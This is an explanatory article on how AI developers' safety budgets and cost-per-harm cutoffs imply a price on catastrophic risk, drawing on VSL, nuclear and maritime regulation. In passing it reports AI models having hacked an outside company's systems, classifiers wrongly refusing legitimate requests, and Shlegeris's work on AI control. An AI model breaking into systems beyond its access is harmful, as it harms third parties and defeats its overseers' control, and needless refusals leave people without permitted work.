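# How safety budgets and cost-per-harm thresholds price catastrophic and tail risks from AI

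## What does it mean for a safety decision to put a price on harm?

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, spend part of their resources on preventing those systems from causing harm, which could range from ordinary mishaps to disasters on the scale of a pandemic or worse. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, use filters to block requests for help with weapons or hacking, and pay researchers to study whether a model might act against its operators' wishes. No company can afford every precaution its staff might propose. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in 2026 that safety work is "resource-intensive" and that the company must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive talent and safety.

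A company that pays for one precaution and turns down another has traded money against harm, even if nobody there thought of it that way. If it refuses to spend $1 million on a measure that would prevent one death on average, it has acted as though preventing that death were worth less than $1 million. A developer's implied price is the value per unit of harm that would make its actual choices consistent with this kind of cost-benefit reasoning. Health services and environmental regulators have argued about such prices for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. AI developers rarely publish how far a given measure lowers a given risk, which is the most important figure for this calculation.

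### Expected harm and tail risk

The calculation deals with harm that may never happen. Expected harm is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possible losses. For example, a developer might believe that a new model has, over its first year, a 9.9% chance of contributing to an accident that kills 10 people and a 0.1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000. The accident adds 0.099 × 10 = 0.99 expected deaths and the attack adds 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, for a total of 10.99. "Expected" here means the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year, and the most likely number of deaths in any one of them is, by far, zero.

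Ten of those eleven expected deaths come from an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. This is tail risk, the risk of losses far larger and less likely than the typical loss. Developers learn little about it from experience, because one could release a hundred such models and most likely never see the attack. Tail risk is also hard to insure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

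A developer has to choose one unit for measuring harm. Deaths are the simplest, but it could instead count injuries, years of healthy life or dollars of damage. In *Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds in Health Care*, the health economist Culyer (2015) complains that a very large number of studies of health programmes in poorer countries measure outcomes in ways that prevent comparison between programmes. Decision-makers who cannot compare their options can hardly choose well among them.

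Now suppose the developer can install a filter that halves the chance of the attack, from 0.1% to 0.05%. Expected deaths fall from 10 to 5. If the filter costs $10 million, the cost per expected harm averted is $10 million ÷ 5, or $2 million per expected death. The filter has only a 1-in-2,000 chance of preventing an attack, and in the other 1,999 cases the company spends the $10 million without changing the death toll.

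### What counts as a cost

A safety budget is the total a developer will give up for safety in money, compute, staff, delay or lost sales, and much of that total is never billed.

When a company assigns staff to safety work, it gives up whatever they would otherwise have built. Anthropic did this in the month before it launched its model Claude Fable 5, when it moved people from various teams to strengthen the model's safeguards. Safety experiments also use compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, which could otherwise go to training the next product. About 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in one sample week in July 2026, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic also screens every action by its internal AI agents before it goes ahead, which came to more than a billion decisions in August. Checks like these use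 compute and, unless they are instantaneous, make the service slower.

Refused requests are harder to see. A classifier, a program that sorts requests into harmful and harmless, makes mistakes in both directions. Anthropic acknowledges that a newer classifier for Fable 5 flags innocent requests more often during routine coding and debugging. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic blocks some higher-risk requests and passes others to a less capable model, and it concedes that some of the blocked requests are legitimate. These mistaken refusals hurt the customer, and also the developer if the customer leaves.

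Safety measures can also cause delays. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside startup. Developers can sometimes avoid a delay by accepting a different drawback. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier instead of waiting for a more precise one, accepting that it would wrongly refuse more requests.

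To compare such costs, someone has to convert them into a common unit such as dollars, and the conversion is rough. If a model would earn $20 million of profit a week, a two-week delay costs up to $40 million, but less if customers buy later. If a filter wrongly refuses a million requests, each worth five cents to the person asking, the loss is $50,000. That estimate could be much too low if one of the requests came from a vaccine researcher.

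### The value of a statistical life

The usual way to judge whether $2 million per expected death is cheap or expensive is to compare it with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people or governments trade money for small reductions in the risk of death, expressed per death averted.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the value of a statistical life (VSL) with an example. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some cause in the coming year, and would pay an average of $100 each to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million. Eliminating the risk would prevent one death on average, so the group's VSL is $10 million. Economists can also infer the VSL from behaviour, such as what people spend on smoke detectors and car safety options, or the extra pay workers get for dangerous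 jobs.

The $10 million is the total paid when 100,000 people each spend $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. The money would prevent one death on average, but nobody in the group knows whose. Someone who pays $100 for this small reduction in risk has not agreed to die for $10 million. The EPA likewise says that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual.

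The history of the term "value of a statistical life" helps explain why it invites this confusion. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the idea to a dispute at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. The analysts had wanted to avoid pricing the lives of the aircrews, which seemed impossible to quantify, so they gave those lives a weight of zero, which in effect priced them at nothing. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious.

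In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling offered a way around the problem by asking what people would pay for small changes in risk rather than what a life is worth. He also introduced the term "value of statistical life" (VSL). Banzhaf recounts that at least one economist now wants to "euthanize" the term because the public takes "value" to mean intrinsic worth and "life" to mean an actual life. The EPA has proposed the term "value of mortality risk" instead, measured in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. On that scale, a VSL of $10 million becomes $10, which sounds less sinister but doesn't change the calculation.

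The definition covers only small changes in risk. EPA rules typically change a person's yearly risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, whom Gilson (2026) interviewed about AI, applies the same $10 million to a 1% risk and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. It is far from obvious that the rate people reveal when buying smoke detectors holds for a risk that large.

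### Budgets, cutoffs and ceilings

A developer that knows each measure's cost and effect still needs a rule for choosing among them. Suppose there are four independent measures, so the number of deaths each one averts doesn't depend on which others the developer adopts.

| Measure | Cost | Expected deaths averted | Cost per expected death averted | Total cost so far | Total deaths averted so far |
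|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 4 | $0.5 million | $2 million | 4 |
| B | $10 million | 5 | $2 million | $12 million | 9 |
| C | $18 million | 3 | $6 million | $30 million | 12 |
| D | $40 million | 2 | $20 million | $70 million | 14 |

One rule is to fix the budget and buy options in order of cost per expected death averted, starting with the lowest, until the money runs out. With $30 million, the developer buys A, B and C, averts 12 expected deaths and has nothing left for D. C costs $6 million per expected death averted, and D costs $20 million. The budget therefore implies a cutoff, the most the developer will pay per expected harm averted, that lies somewhere between those two figures, but the choice doesn't show exactly where.

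Another rule is to announce the cutoff (also called a cost-per-harm threshold) and fund every measure below it, whatever the total cost. In this example, a developer that uses a VSL of $10 million as its cutoff also buys A, B and C, and learns afterwards that the total is $30 million.

The two rules are so closely tied that Culyer denies anyone can set a cutoff independently of the budget. He pictures health treatments as books on a shelf, with height showing how much health each dollar buys and thickness showing total cost. The buyer starts with the tallest book and moves toward shorter ones until the money runs out, and the last book bought marks the cutoff. A bigger budget reaches shorter books, so the highest price paid per unit of health goes up. A cutoff that ignores the budget lets expensive treatments use up the money before cheaper and more effective ones get any. For example, Tanzania's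 list of essential medicines includes a cancer drug that costs about £144,000 per year of healthy life gained in England and Wales, while one estimate of what Tanzania's health system can sensibly pay for such a year is at most $912. A developer that bought D first, perhaps because it looked the most impressive, would have the same problem. It would spend $40 million to avert 2 expected deaths, when $30 million could have averted 12.

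A risk ceiling, by contrast, limits the probability or expected amount of harm, whatever it costs to meet. Suppose the model carries 20 expected deaths before any precautions and the ceiling is 7. A, B and C together bring the figure down to 8, so the developer must also buy D, even if D costs $400 million, or $200 million per expected death averted. Its only other way to comply is to keep the model off the market. Limits of this kind exist in law. The EPA notes that some American environmental statutes prohibit cost-benefit analysis, citing the air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act.

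The rules differ most clearly when a new safety measure becomes available. Suppose a fifth measure, E, averts 4 expected deaths for $16 million, or $4 million each. The developer with a fixed $30 million replaces C with E and averts 13 expected deaths instead of 12. The developer with a $10 million cutoff keeps C and adds E, so its spending rises from $30 million to $46 million. The developer under the ceiling can now get down to 7 expected deaths with A, B and E alone, which cuts its spending from $70 million to $28 million. The new measure makes the first developer safer for about the same money and the second safer at greater expense, while the third mainly saves money.

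All of this depends on assumptions that often fail for real precautions, such as the assumption that a precaution can be bought in part. *Cost-effectiveness thresholds* (Thokala, Ochalek and colleagues, 2018) works through a similar exercise with seven treatments and a health budget of £50 million. Buying in order of value for money funds two treatments in full and 36% of a third. If the third treatment can't be divided, the best package leaves it out and instead includes the two treatments that offer the worst value for money, because they fit within the remaining budget. Many AI precautions probably can't be divided either, since half of a secure data centre protects very little.

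Independence between safeguards is the shakier assumption for AI. If B and C are two filters that mostly catch the same attackers, C might avert 3 expected deaths on its own but only 1 once B is running. C's cost per expected death averted then rises from $6 million to $18 million, so a developer with a $10 million cutoff should reject it.

### Average and marginal price

The average price is total cost divided by total harm averted, while the marginal price is the cost of averting the last unit of harm. The newsletter Platypus Economics calculates an average price for airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on them and about 5,000 people survive as a result, so the average is $1.2 million per life. Against a VSL of around $10 million, airbags as a whole are well worth their cost, but adding one more to every car might not be. If the extra airbags cost $2 billion a year and saved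 100 people, the marginal price would be $20 million per life, twice the VSL, while the average over all airbags would rise only to about $1.6 million.

The cutoff is a marginal price, so the average cost per death averted can't substitute for it. In the four-measure example, A, B and C avert 12 expected deaths for $30 million, an average of $2.5 million per death, but the marginal price is C's $6 million. Adding D raises the average to $5 million. A developer that published only that average would seem to be spending well within a $10 million VSL, even though its last $40 million averted expected deaths at $20 million each. A low average may also mean that a developer funded a few cheap measures and stopped early, leaving other good measures unfunded.

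Even the marginal price is reliable only for measures that are small relative to the budget, as Thokala and colleagues point out. For example, a large measure F might avert 7 expected deaths for $28 million. At $4 million per death, it looks better than C. But a developer with $30 million can afford F only by giving up both B and C, which together avert 8 expected deaths for the same $28 million.

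## How can the price be read off from what a developer does and declines to do?

Suppose a developer values averting one expected death at v dollars. A measure that costs C dollars and averts H expected deaths is then worth v × H dollars to the developer, and buying it makes sense only if v × H is at least C. If the developer buys the measure, this implies that v is at least C/H, and if the developer declines, that v is at most C/H.

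A single decision can set a lower or an upper limit on the price, but not both. Jack Carlson's 1963 dissertation examined the US Air Force's purchase of an ejection capsule for B-58 bomber crews. The capsule would cost $80 million to design and would save one to three lives a year. According to lecture slides by Parman (2017), Carlson concluded that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at no less than $1.17 million to $9.0 million, depending on the assumptions. The purchase sets no upper limit, because the Air Force might have been willing to pay far more.

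American speed limits are the opposite case. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and forty did so at once. In effect, they refused a safety measure, the lower limit, to save drivers time. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimate that drivers in 21 of those states saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage that time was worth $1.54 million, so the states seem to have valued preventing a death at no more than that.

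When a developer buys some safety measures and refuses others, its choices put a lower and an upper limit on the price it assigns to harm. If it buys A, B and C from the previous section's example and refuses D, the purchases set the lower limit and the refusal sets the upper one.

| Measure | Decision | Implied price per expected death averted | Implied price if the developer thinks every probability is ten times lower |
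|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buys | At least $0.5 million | At least $5 million |
| B | Buys | At least $2 million | At least $20 million |
| C | Buys | At least $6 million | At least $60 million |
| D | Refuses | At most $20 million | At most $200 million |

The implied price lies between $6 million and $20 million per death prevented. Only measures C and D determine this range, because a developer willing to pay $6 million to prevent a death will also pay $2 million.

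### Low values or low estimates of risk

The last column of the table shows the implied price if the developer thinks every accident and attack is ten times less likely than the outsider who did the calculation assumed. By the developer's estimate, each measure then averts a tenth as many deaths, so the same purchases imply a price between $60 million and $200 million.

The error is more serious when a developer spends little, because it can make the developer look callous. Suppose the developer buys only A. The outsider's figures imply a price between $0.5 million and $2 million, well below the $10 million VSL that American regulators use. The developer's own figures imply a price between $5 million and $20 million, which is ordinary. It may value lives as much as a regulator does and disagree with the outsider only about how large the danger is.

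An outsider can't tell from the purchases which description is right, because v and H affect them only through the product v × H. Dividing H by ten and multiplying v by ten leaves every decision unchanged, so observing more decisions of the same kind wouldn't help. They could look for a decision where nobody disputes the risk, such as fire safety in the company's offices, but a company may well value its employees' lives differently from those of strangers.

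The developer might also accept the outsider's view of the danger but doubt that the measure works. Measure B was a filter that halved the chance of an attack and so averted 5 of 10 expected deaths for $10 million. Someone who thinks it would stop only one attack in twenty expects it to avert half a death, at $20 million per death. The evidence leaves plenty of room for such disagreement. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. The states that raised their speed limits were much better informed than AI developers are. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, rely on lawmakers having known the trade-off, and can point to a widely circulated National Research Council report on speed and road deaths as evidence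 that they did.

Economists know this as a general problem. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) warns that the same observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. He recommends asking people for their subjective probabilities instead of assuming them.

A price inferred from a regulator's decisions can mislead if the regulator didn't believe the risk estimates used to calculate it. In *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, Van Houtven and Cropper (1996) inferred prices from the US EPA's decisions on 245 uses of pesticides on food crops. The agency seemed willing to pay about $51 million per cancer case averted among workers who applied the pesticides, but always less than $100,000 among people who ate the food. Van Houtven and Cropper suggest that regulators didn't believe the official estimates of dietary risk. One estimate attributed 200 cancer cases a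 year to macadamia nuts sprayed with the fungicide benomyl, on the assumption that residues stayed at the legal maximum until people ate the nuts.

The two explanations can have the same result for the people at risk. Finkel and Johnson point out in *The Limits of Self-Interest* that an agency will reject rules worth having whether it underestimates a risk or undervalues reducing it. The remedies differ, though, because better evidence might persuade a developer that underestimates the danger but would do little to change one that doesn't care.

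### Overlapping measures, missing costs and side benefits

Even if everyone agrees about the danger, H has to be the additional harm a measure removes, given the measures already in place. If B and C overlap as in the previous section, so that C averts only 1 further death, buying C implies a price of at least $18 million. The refusal of D at $20 million then puts the price between $18 million and $20 million. That range is narrow, but it depends entirely on a guess about the overlap.

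The guess can matter far more than that. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the chance is 10%. Suppose a developer has one such technique and pays $90 million for a second, and 1,000 people would die if every technique in use failed. If the failures are independent, the second technique cuts expected deaths from 100 to 10, and the purchase implies a price of at least $1 million per life. If they always coincide, it averts no deaths, and no price on a life could justify buying it. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses.

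An outsider who misses part of a measure's cost will also set every limit too low and make the developer look less willing to pay for safety than it is. The cost of delay is the most likely to be missed. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors, and models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If measure B also delays a release by a week and forfeits $20 million of profit, its cost per expected death averted rises from $2 million to $6 million.

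Outsiders can also overestimate the cost of safety measures. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that spending 100 times the usual compute on the riskiest 0.1% of an AI system's actions adds only about 10% to total compute. An outsider who assumed that every action got 100 times the usual compute would overestimate the extra compute a thousandfold.

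Some safety measures partly pay for themselves, so the profit motive alone produces some safety spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *Fortune* that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic also warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), accidents raise firms' own costs, so both the AI provider and the firms that build on its model invest in safety.

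The correction is to subtract the side benefits from the cost before dividing. If measure B costs $10 million and attracts customers worth $8 million in profit, the developer gives up only $2 million for 5 expected deaths averted, so the purchase implies a price of at least $0.4 million. If the customers are worth $12 million, a developer that cared nothing for human life would still buy B, so the purchase is no evidence of the developer's price. Side benefits also tighten the upper limit implied by a refusal. A developer that turns down D although it would bring in $10 million has refused to pay a net $30 million for 2 deaths averted, which lowers the upper limit from $20 million to $15 million.

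A company's own statements are a risky basis for estimating these benefits, because it has reason to tell investors that safety is good for business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

### When the limits contradict each other

Sometimes no single price is consistent with every decision. In 1985 the EPA announced plans to ban asbestos in 39 products, but it later exempted some of them. It banned asbestos in automatic transmission components at a cost of $500 million per cancer case averted, which implies a price of at least $500 million, but it didn't ban asbestos packing at $43 million per case, which implies a price of at most $43 million.

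Van Houtven and Cropper handled this by assuming that each decision also depended on something unobserved, such as politics, and then finding the price that made the full set of decisions most likely. They arrived at $49 million, and their model correctly predicted 87% of the decisions. The model is compatible with the decision on transmission components because so little was at stake. That ban would cost $200,000 and avert 0.0004 cancer cases, so almost any other consideration could have tipped the decision. A contradiction between two decisions with much more at stake would be harder to dismiss.

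A contradiction can also mean that the rule changed. In the same study, the implied price for emission standards on toxic air pollutants was $16 million per cancer case until 1987, when a court ruled that the EPA could consider costs only after it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Afterwards the implied price was $194 million, though the agency may have valued a life the same throughout. Likewise, if a developer buys D for $40 million solely to get under a risk ceiling, the purchase reveals the ceiling but doesn't show that the developer would pay at least $20 million to prevent a death.

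Fixed budgets also create contradictory implied prices. The developer with $30 million did best to skip the large measure F, which was too big for the budget. Yet buying measure C implies a price of at least $6 million, while refusing F implies a price of at most $4 million.

If none of these explanations applies, the developer is probably wasting money. Suppose one department buys measures A and D while another refuses B and C. The company then pays $42 million to avert 6 expected deaths when it could have averted 12 for $30 million. The departments may never have compared their choices, in which case each has its own implied price, and the average wouldn't accurately describe either department.

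A few consistent decisions aren't strong evidence of a deliberate price either. Four measures allow 16 combinations of purchases and refusals, and 5 of these fit some single price: buying nothing, A alone, A and B, the first three, or all four. A developer that tossed a coin for each measure would look consistent 31% of the time.

### Shlegeris's safety-usefulness model

The inference so far assumes that the developer is a single decision-maker choosing precautions for its own reasons. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examines when that assumption holds. In this model, a developer will give up some of an AI system's usefulness to make it safer, but only up to a limit. People who want more safety can invent measures that achieve more for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to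 give up more usefulness, which Shlegeris calls increasing the safety budget.

The model fits what Shlegeris calls a "rushed reasonable developer", one that shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is under too much competitive pressure to slow down. It might have a competitor a year behind and believe that being overtaken would be disastrous. Such a developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the money and delay they require, but delay can itself cause harm. Suppose a measure averts 5 expected deaths from the developer's own model but delays it enough for a careless rival to cause 6 more. The developer should refuse the measure even if it costs no money. An outsider who counted only the money would conclude that the developer places no value on life. However, a developer that merely wanted to win the race could give the same explanation, and an outsider couldn't tell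 the two apart by their choices.

In the model, making such developers more capable leads them to spend more on safety, because each further bit of progress is worth less to them. Shlegeris thinks the effect is weaker in practice because advances leak to competitors.

Under "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risks than the advocates do, but the advocates have some influence over it. Employees might threaten to quit, for example. In the simplest case, the company agrees to concessions up to some total cost and lets the employees choose them. If they get $30 million and choose well, they buy A, B and C, and the implied price is again between $6 million and $20 million. But that figure now depends on how badly the company wants to keep its staff, and the employees might value a death averted at $50 million while the executives value it at nothing.

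Shlegeris's essay *Ten people on the inside* describes a bleaker hypothetical, in which ten worried employees work at a company that doesn't take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously. They have perhaps 3% of the company's compute and can do only what creates almost no work for anyone else. A commenter who draws on experience at Google puts the share nearer 0.3% and objects that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work. If that is right, compute is a poor measure of what these employees can do, since they would run out of their colleagues' patience first.

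The model fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs about what is dangerous differ from the company's. A company criticized by poorly informed staff will buy whatever placates them most cheaply. One that answers to outside risk assessors will work on the problems those assessors can explain to their own audience, and one that answers to a legislature will install the measures named in the law. Suppose D is a conspicuous project that critics admire and B is a dull filter they have never heard of. The company may well buy D at $20 million per expected death averted and refuse B at $2 million. It would be a mistake to infer a price on harm from these choices, because the company chose D to win approval.

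A former OpenAI employee, commenting on *Ten people on the inside*, says that many policies promoted by safety advocates, including the commenter, were mostly for show and valuable chiefly as costly signals. *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999) found something similar in government. In 130 clean-ups of hazardous waste sites, politics and biased perceptions of risk largely determined the level of risk regulators aimed for.

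Shlegeris notes that a legal limit on the total risk of an AI takeover would restore the incentive to buy effective measures, because the developer would want to meet the limit as cheaply as possible. But he doubts such a limit would work. He expects the real risk to be so high that regulators would find it insane, so companies would use inaccurate risk assessments to appear to comply.

The idea of a "safety budget" is useful when whoever chooses the measures has a roughly fixed amount to give up and spends it where it reduces risk most. One way to check is to see where the savings go when a measure becomes cheaper. If measure B's price falls by $5 million and the developer spends that money on another precaution, it has a safety budget. If the money goes back to the product team, the developer was paying for particular measures, and a campaign to raise its overall safety spending might produce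 little except more of the measures critics happen to like. Shlegeris expects both situations to occur as companies develop dangerous AI.

### The records an outsider would need

An outsider would first need to know which safeguards the developer turned down. The safeguards it bought give only a lower limit on what it would pay to prevent a given harm, and companies have more reason to announce the safeguards they adopt than the ones they reject. Van Houtven and Cropper could use the EPA's files to study rejected bans as well as adopted ones, but even the EPA had cost and cancer estimates for only 31 of the 39 asbestos products.

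For each option, the developer would have to record how likely it thought the harm was, how much it expected the measure to help, and which other safeguards it assumed would be running. Van Houtven and Cropper used the EPA's own estimates, even where these were wrong, because they wanted to know what the agency believed when it decided. The developer should write its estimates down before the decision, because afterwards it could choose a probability that makes rejecting the measure look sensible. It would also need to list the full cost, including compute, delay and lost sales, as well as any profit it expected from the measure.

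Finally, the record should include who made the decision and under what constraint. If a developer declined a safety measure because the year's money had run out, or bought one because the law required it, that decision doesn't give the same information as a free choice.

Some American agencies already do part of this by publishing what the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* calls "break-even" analyses, which calculate how much a rule's health benefits would have to be worth to equal its cost. Where the benefit is deaths averted, the break-even value per death averted is C/H.

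A developer might record in its entry for D that its safety team expected the measure to avert 2 deaths with A, B and C already running, that it would cost $40 million and bring in $3 million, and that the chief executive refused it as too expensive. The implied price is then at most $37 million ÷ 2, or $18.5 million per expected death averted. An outsider who thinks D would have averted 20 deaths would calculate a price of at most $1.85 million from the same refusal and might accuse the company of undervaluing life. After reading the entry, the outsider could see that they and the company disagree about the risk, and could ask the safety team how it estimated 2 deaths.

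## What prices on harm do other industries and regulators state openly?

Some regulators announce in advance what they will pay to prevent harm, most clearly in nuclear power and shipping. British safety law also weighs cost against risk but favours safety more heavily. Aviation and spaceflight rely on limits that apply regardless of cost.

### The price of radiation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, prices radiation instead of deaths. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person. If 1,000 people each receive a thousandth of a rem, their collective dose is one person-rem. Nobody can trace an individual cancer to a dose that small, but scientists can estimate how many cancer deaths a large collective dose will cause on average. The NRC multiplies that rate by a VSL:

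dollars per person-rem = VSL × expected deaths per person-rem

The latest revision multiplies $9.0 million by 0.00058 to get about $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. The $9.0 million is the average of the values of a statistical life used by the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency (Federal Register, 2022).

The NRC adopted its original price of $1,000 per person-rem in 1975 without such a derivation. According to *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, the question came up at a 1974 hearing on the small amounts of radioactive material that plants release in normal operation. Published studies valued a person-rem at anything from $10 to $980. The Commission found no consensus and chose a figure slightly above the highest estimate "as an interim measure". In 1983 it proposed the same figure for decisions about severe accidents,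 but dropped it from the final policy after commenters disagreed. Staff kept using it, for example when they weighed design changes to limit severe accidents at the Limerick, Comanche Peak and Watts Bar plants after a 1989 court ruling.

| Year | Price per person-rem | Basis | Price per cancer death, at 0.00058 deaths per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | Interim judgement | $1.7 million |
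| 1995 | $2,000 | $3 million VSL × 0.00073, rounded down | $3.4 million |
| 2022 | $5,200 | $9.0 million VSL × 0.00058 | $9.0 million |

The last column applies the latest risk estimate to all three prices and makes no adjustment for inflation.

The NRC (1995) doubled its price from $1,000 to $2,000 per person-rem but narrowed what it covered. The old price had come to stand for all losses outside the plant, including damaged property, while the new one covered only health. The NRC also began to discount the price, so that a dose averted in the future counted for less than one averted now. At a discount rate of 7% a year, if the averted doses are spread evenly over 30 years, the $2,000 is worth an average of about $830 today. For long-lasting equipment, the new price could therefore be lower than the old one.

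Prices like these change slowly. NRC staff began work on the latest revision in 2009, and McCree (2017), in *Proposed Revision to NUREG-1530*, asked the Commission for permission to publish it. The NRC issued it in 2022, when the regulation on radioactive waste systems still used the interim price of $1,000 from 1975. A company designing such a system had to use a price equivalent to about $1.7 million per death, while NRC staff considering a new safety requirement used $9.0 million.

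### A reactor calculation

The NRC can order whatever it considers necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, and it applies its price only to improvements beyond that level. To require such an improvement at an existing plant, it must generally find that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost.

Suppose a plant with 30 years left to run has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem. A new cooling valve would halve that chance and cost $1 million. The valve would avert an average of 10 person-rem a year (2,000,000 × 0.000005), which is worth $52,000 at the 2022 price.

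Over 30 years that comes to $1.56 million, well above the cost. But even if everyone agrees on the price and the risk, the result depends on the rate at which the NRC discounts future benefits. At 3% a year the total falls to $1.02 million and the valve barely passes, while at 7% it falls to about $645,000 and the valve fails.

The analyst must also count property damage. If the accident would cause $10 billion of damage outside the plant, the valve averts another $50,000 of expected loss a year, and the total benefit is about $1.27 million even at a 7% discount rate. But the valve averts only 0.17 expected deaths in 30 years (300 person-rem × 0.00058), so the NRC could still decide that it isn't a substantial increase in protection. A developer that funded every measure below its cutoff would not have that reason to refuse.

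The price per person-rem is meant for low doses spread over many people. The NRC gives its staff separate guidance on when to use a higher figure, because a rem can do more harm when people receive a large dose quickly. The NRC also notes that nuclear companies often pay more than its price to reduce their own workers' exposure, because of staffing constraints and labour costs. This spending partly pays for itself, so the companies' higher price doesn't reflect concern for workers alone.

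### The cost of averting a death at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for ships, uses a method called formal safety assessment. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* traces the method partly to the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which an oil platform explosion in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain proposed the method to the IMO in 1993, and the IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002.

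Analysts first list the hazards and estimate how often each would cause an accident and how many people it would kill. They then propose safety measures, compare costs with benefits and make a recommendation. IACS's *Editorial changes to the Revised FSA Guidelines* (2024), from an association of the societies that inspect and certify ships, gives the two formulas for the comparison:

gross cost of averting a fatality = added cost ÷ reduction in expected deaths

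net cost of averting a fatality = (added cost − economic benefit) ÷ reduction in expected deaths

Both are versions of the cost per expected harm averted. The net version makes the correction for side benefits described in the previous section.

For years, the guidelines suggested a $3 million cutoff for accidents that involve both deaths and injuries. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed raising it to $8.7 million, or $4.35 million for accidents that involve only deaths. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed to an updated threshold in December 2024, according to DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 109)*. Türk Loydu, a Turkish classification society, describes higher cost-effectiveness criteria as one of the main changes.

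The increase was overdue. The guidelines call for an annual update, either by about 5% or by a formula based on social indicators such as income and life expectancy. Going from $3 million to $8.7 million would take about 22 yearly increases of 5%. Like the NRC, the IMO left its price unchanged for a long time even though it knew the figure would go out of date.

The old and proposed cutoffs can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a fire-detection system costs $200,000 over a ship's life and averts 0.04 expected deaths, along with some injuries. Its gross cost is $5 million per death averted, which fails the old $3 million cutoff but passes the proposed $8.7 million one. If the system also saves $100,000 of cargo, its net cost is $2.5 million per death averted, which passes both.

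An analyst who likes the system therefore has a reason to value the cargo generously. The text that Germany and IACS discuss recommends considering gross cost first, because people can exaggerate the economic benefits of a measure they favour and those benefits add uncertainty. They also warn that ranking measures by cost per death averted tends to favour those that achieve little. A $1,000 poster that averts 0.001 expected deaths costs $1 million per death averted and ranks above the fire-detection system, but does a fortieth as much good.

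IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) lists about two dozen such studies since the method began. Several in the 2000s dealt with bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as grain and ore. IACS cites later submissions, by France and Germany among others, showing that the recommended measures reduced the risk as the studies had predicted. IACS isn't a neutral judge, since it carried out some of the studies. Still, these follow-ups are valuable because they test the estimated risk reduction, which is usually the weakest number in the calculation. That only about two dozen studies were done in three decades suggests the method is too laborious for routine decisions.

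### Gross disproportion and the three bands

British employers have a general duty to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed in an underground collapse, the Court of Appeal held that this duty let an employer refuse a precaution if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, still applies this test. It prices the benefit of a precaution using a value of preventing a fatality, the British counterpart of the VSL.

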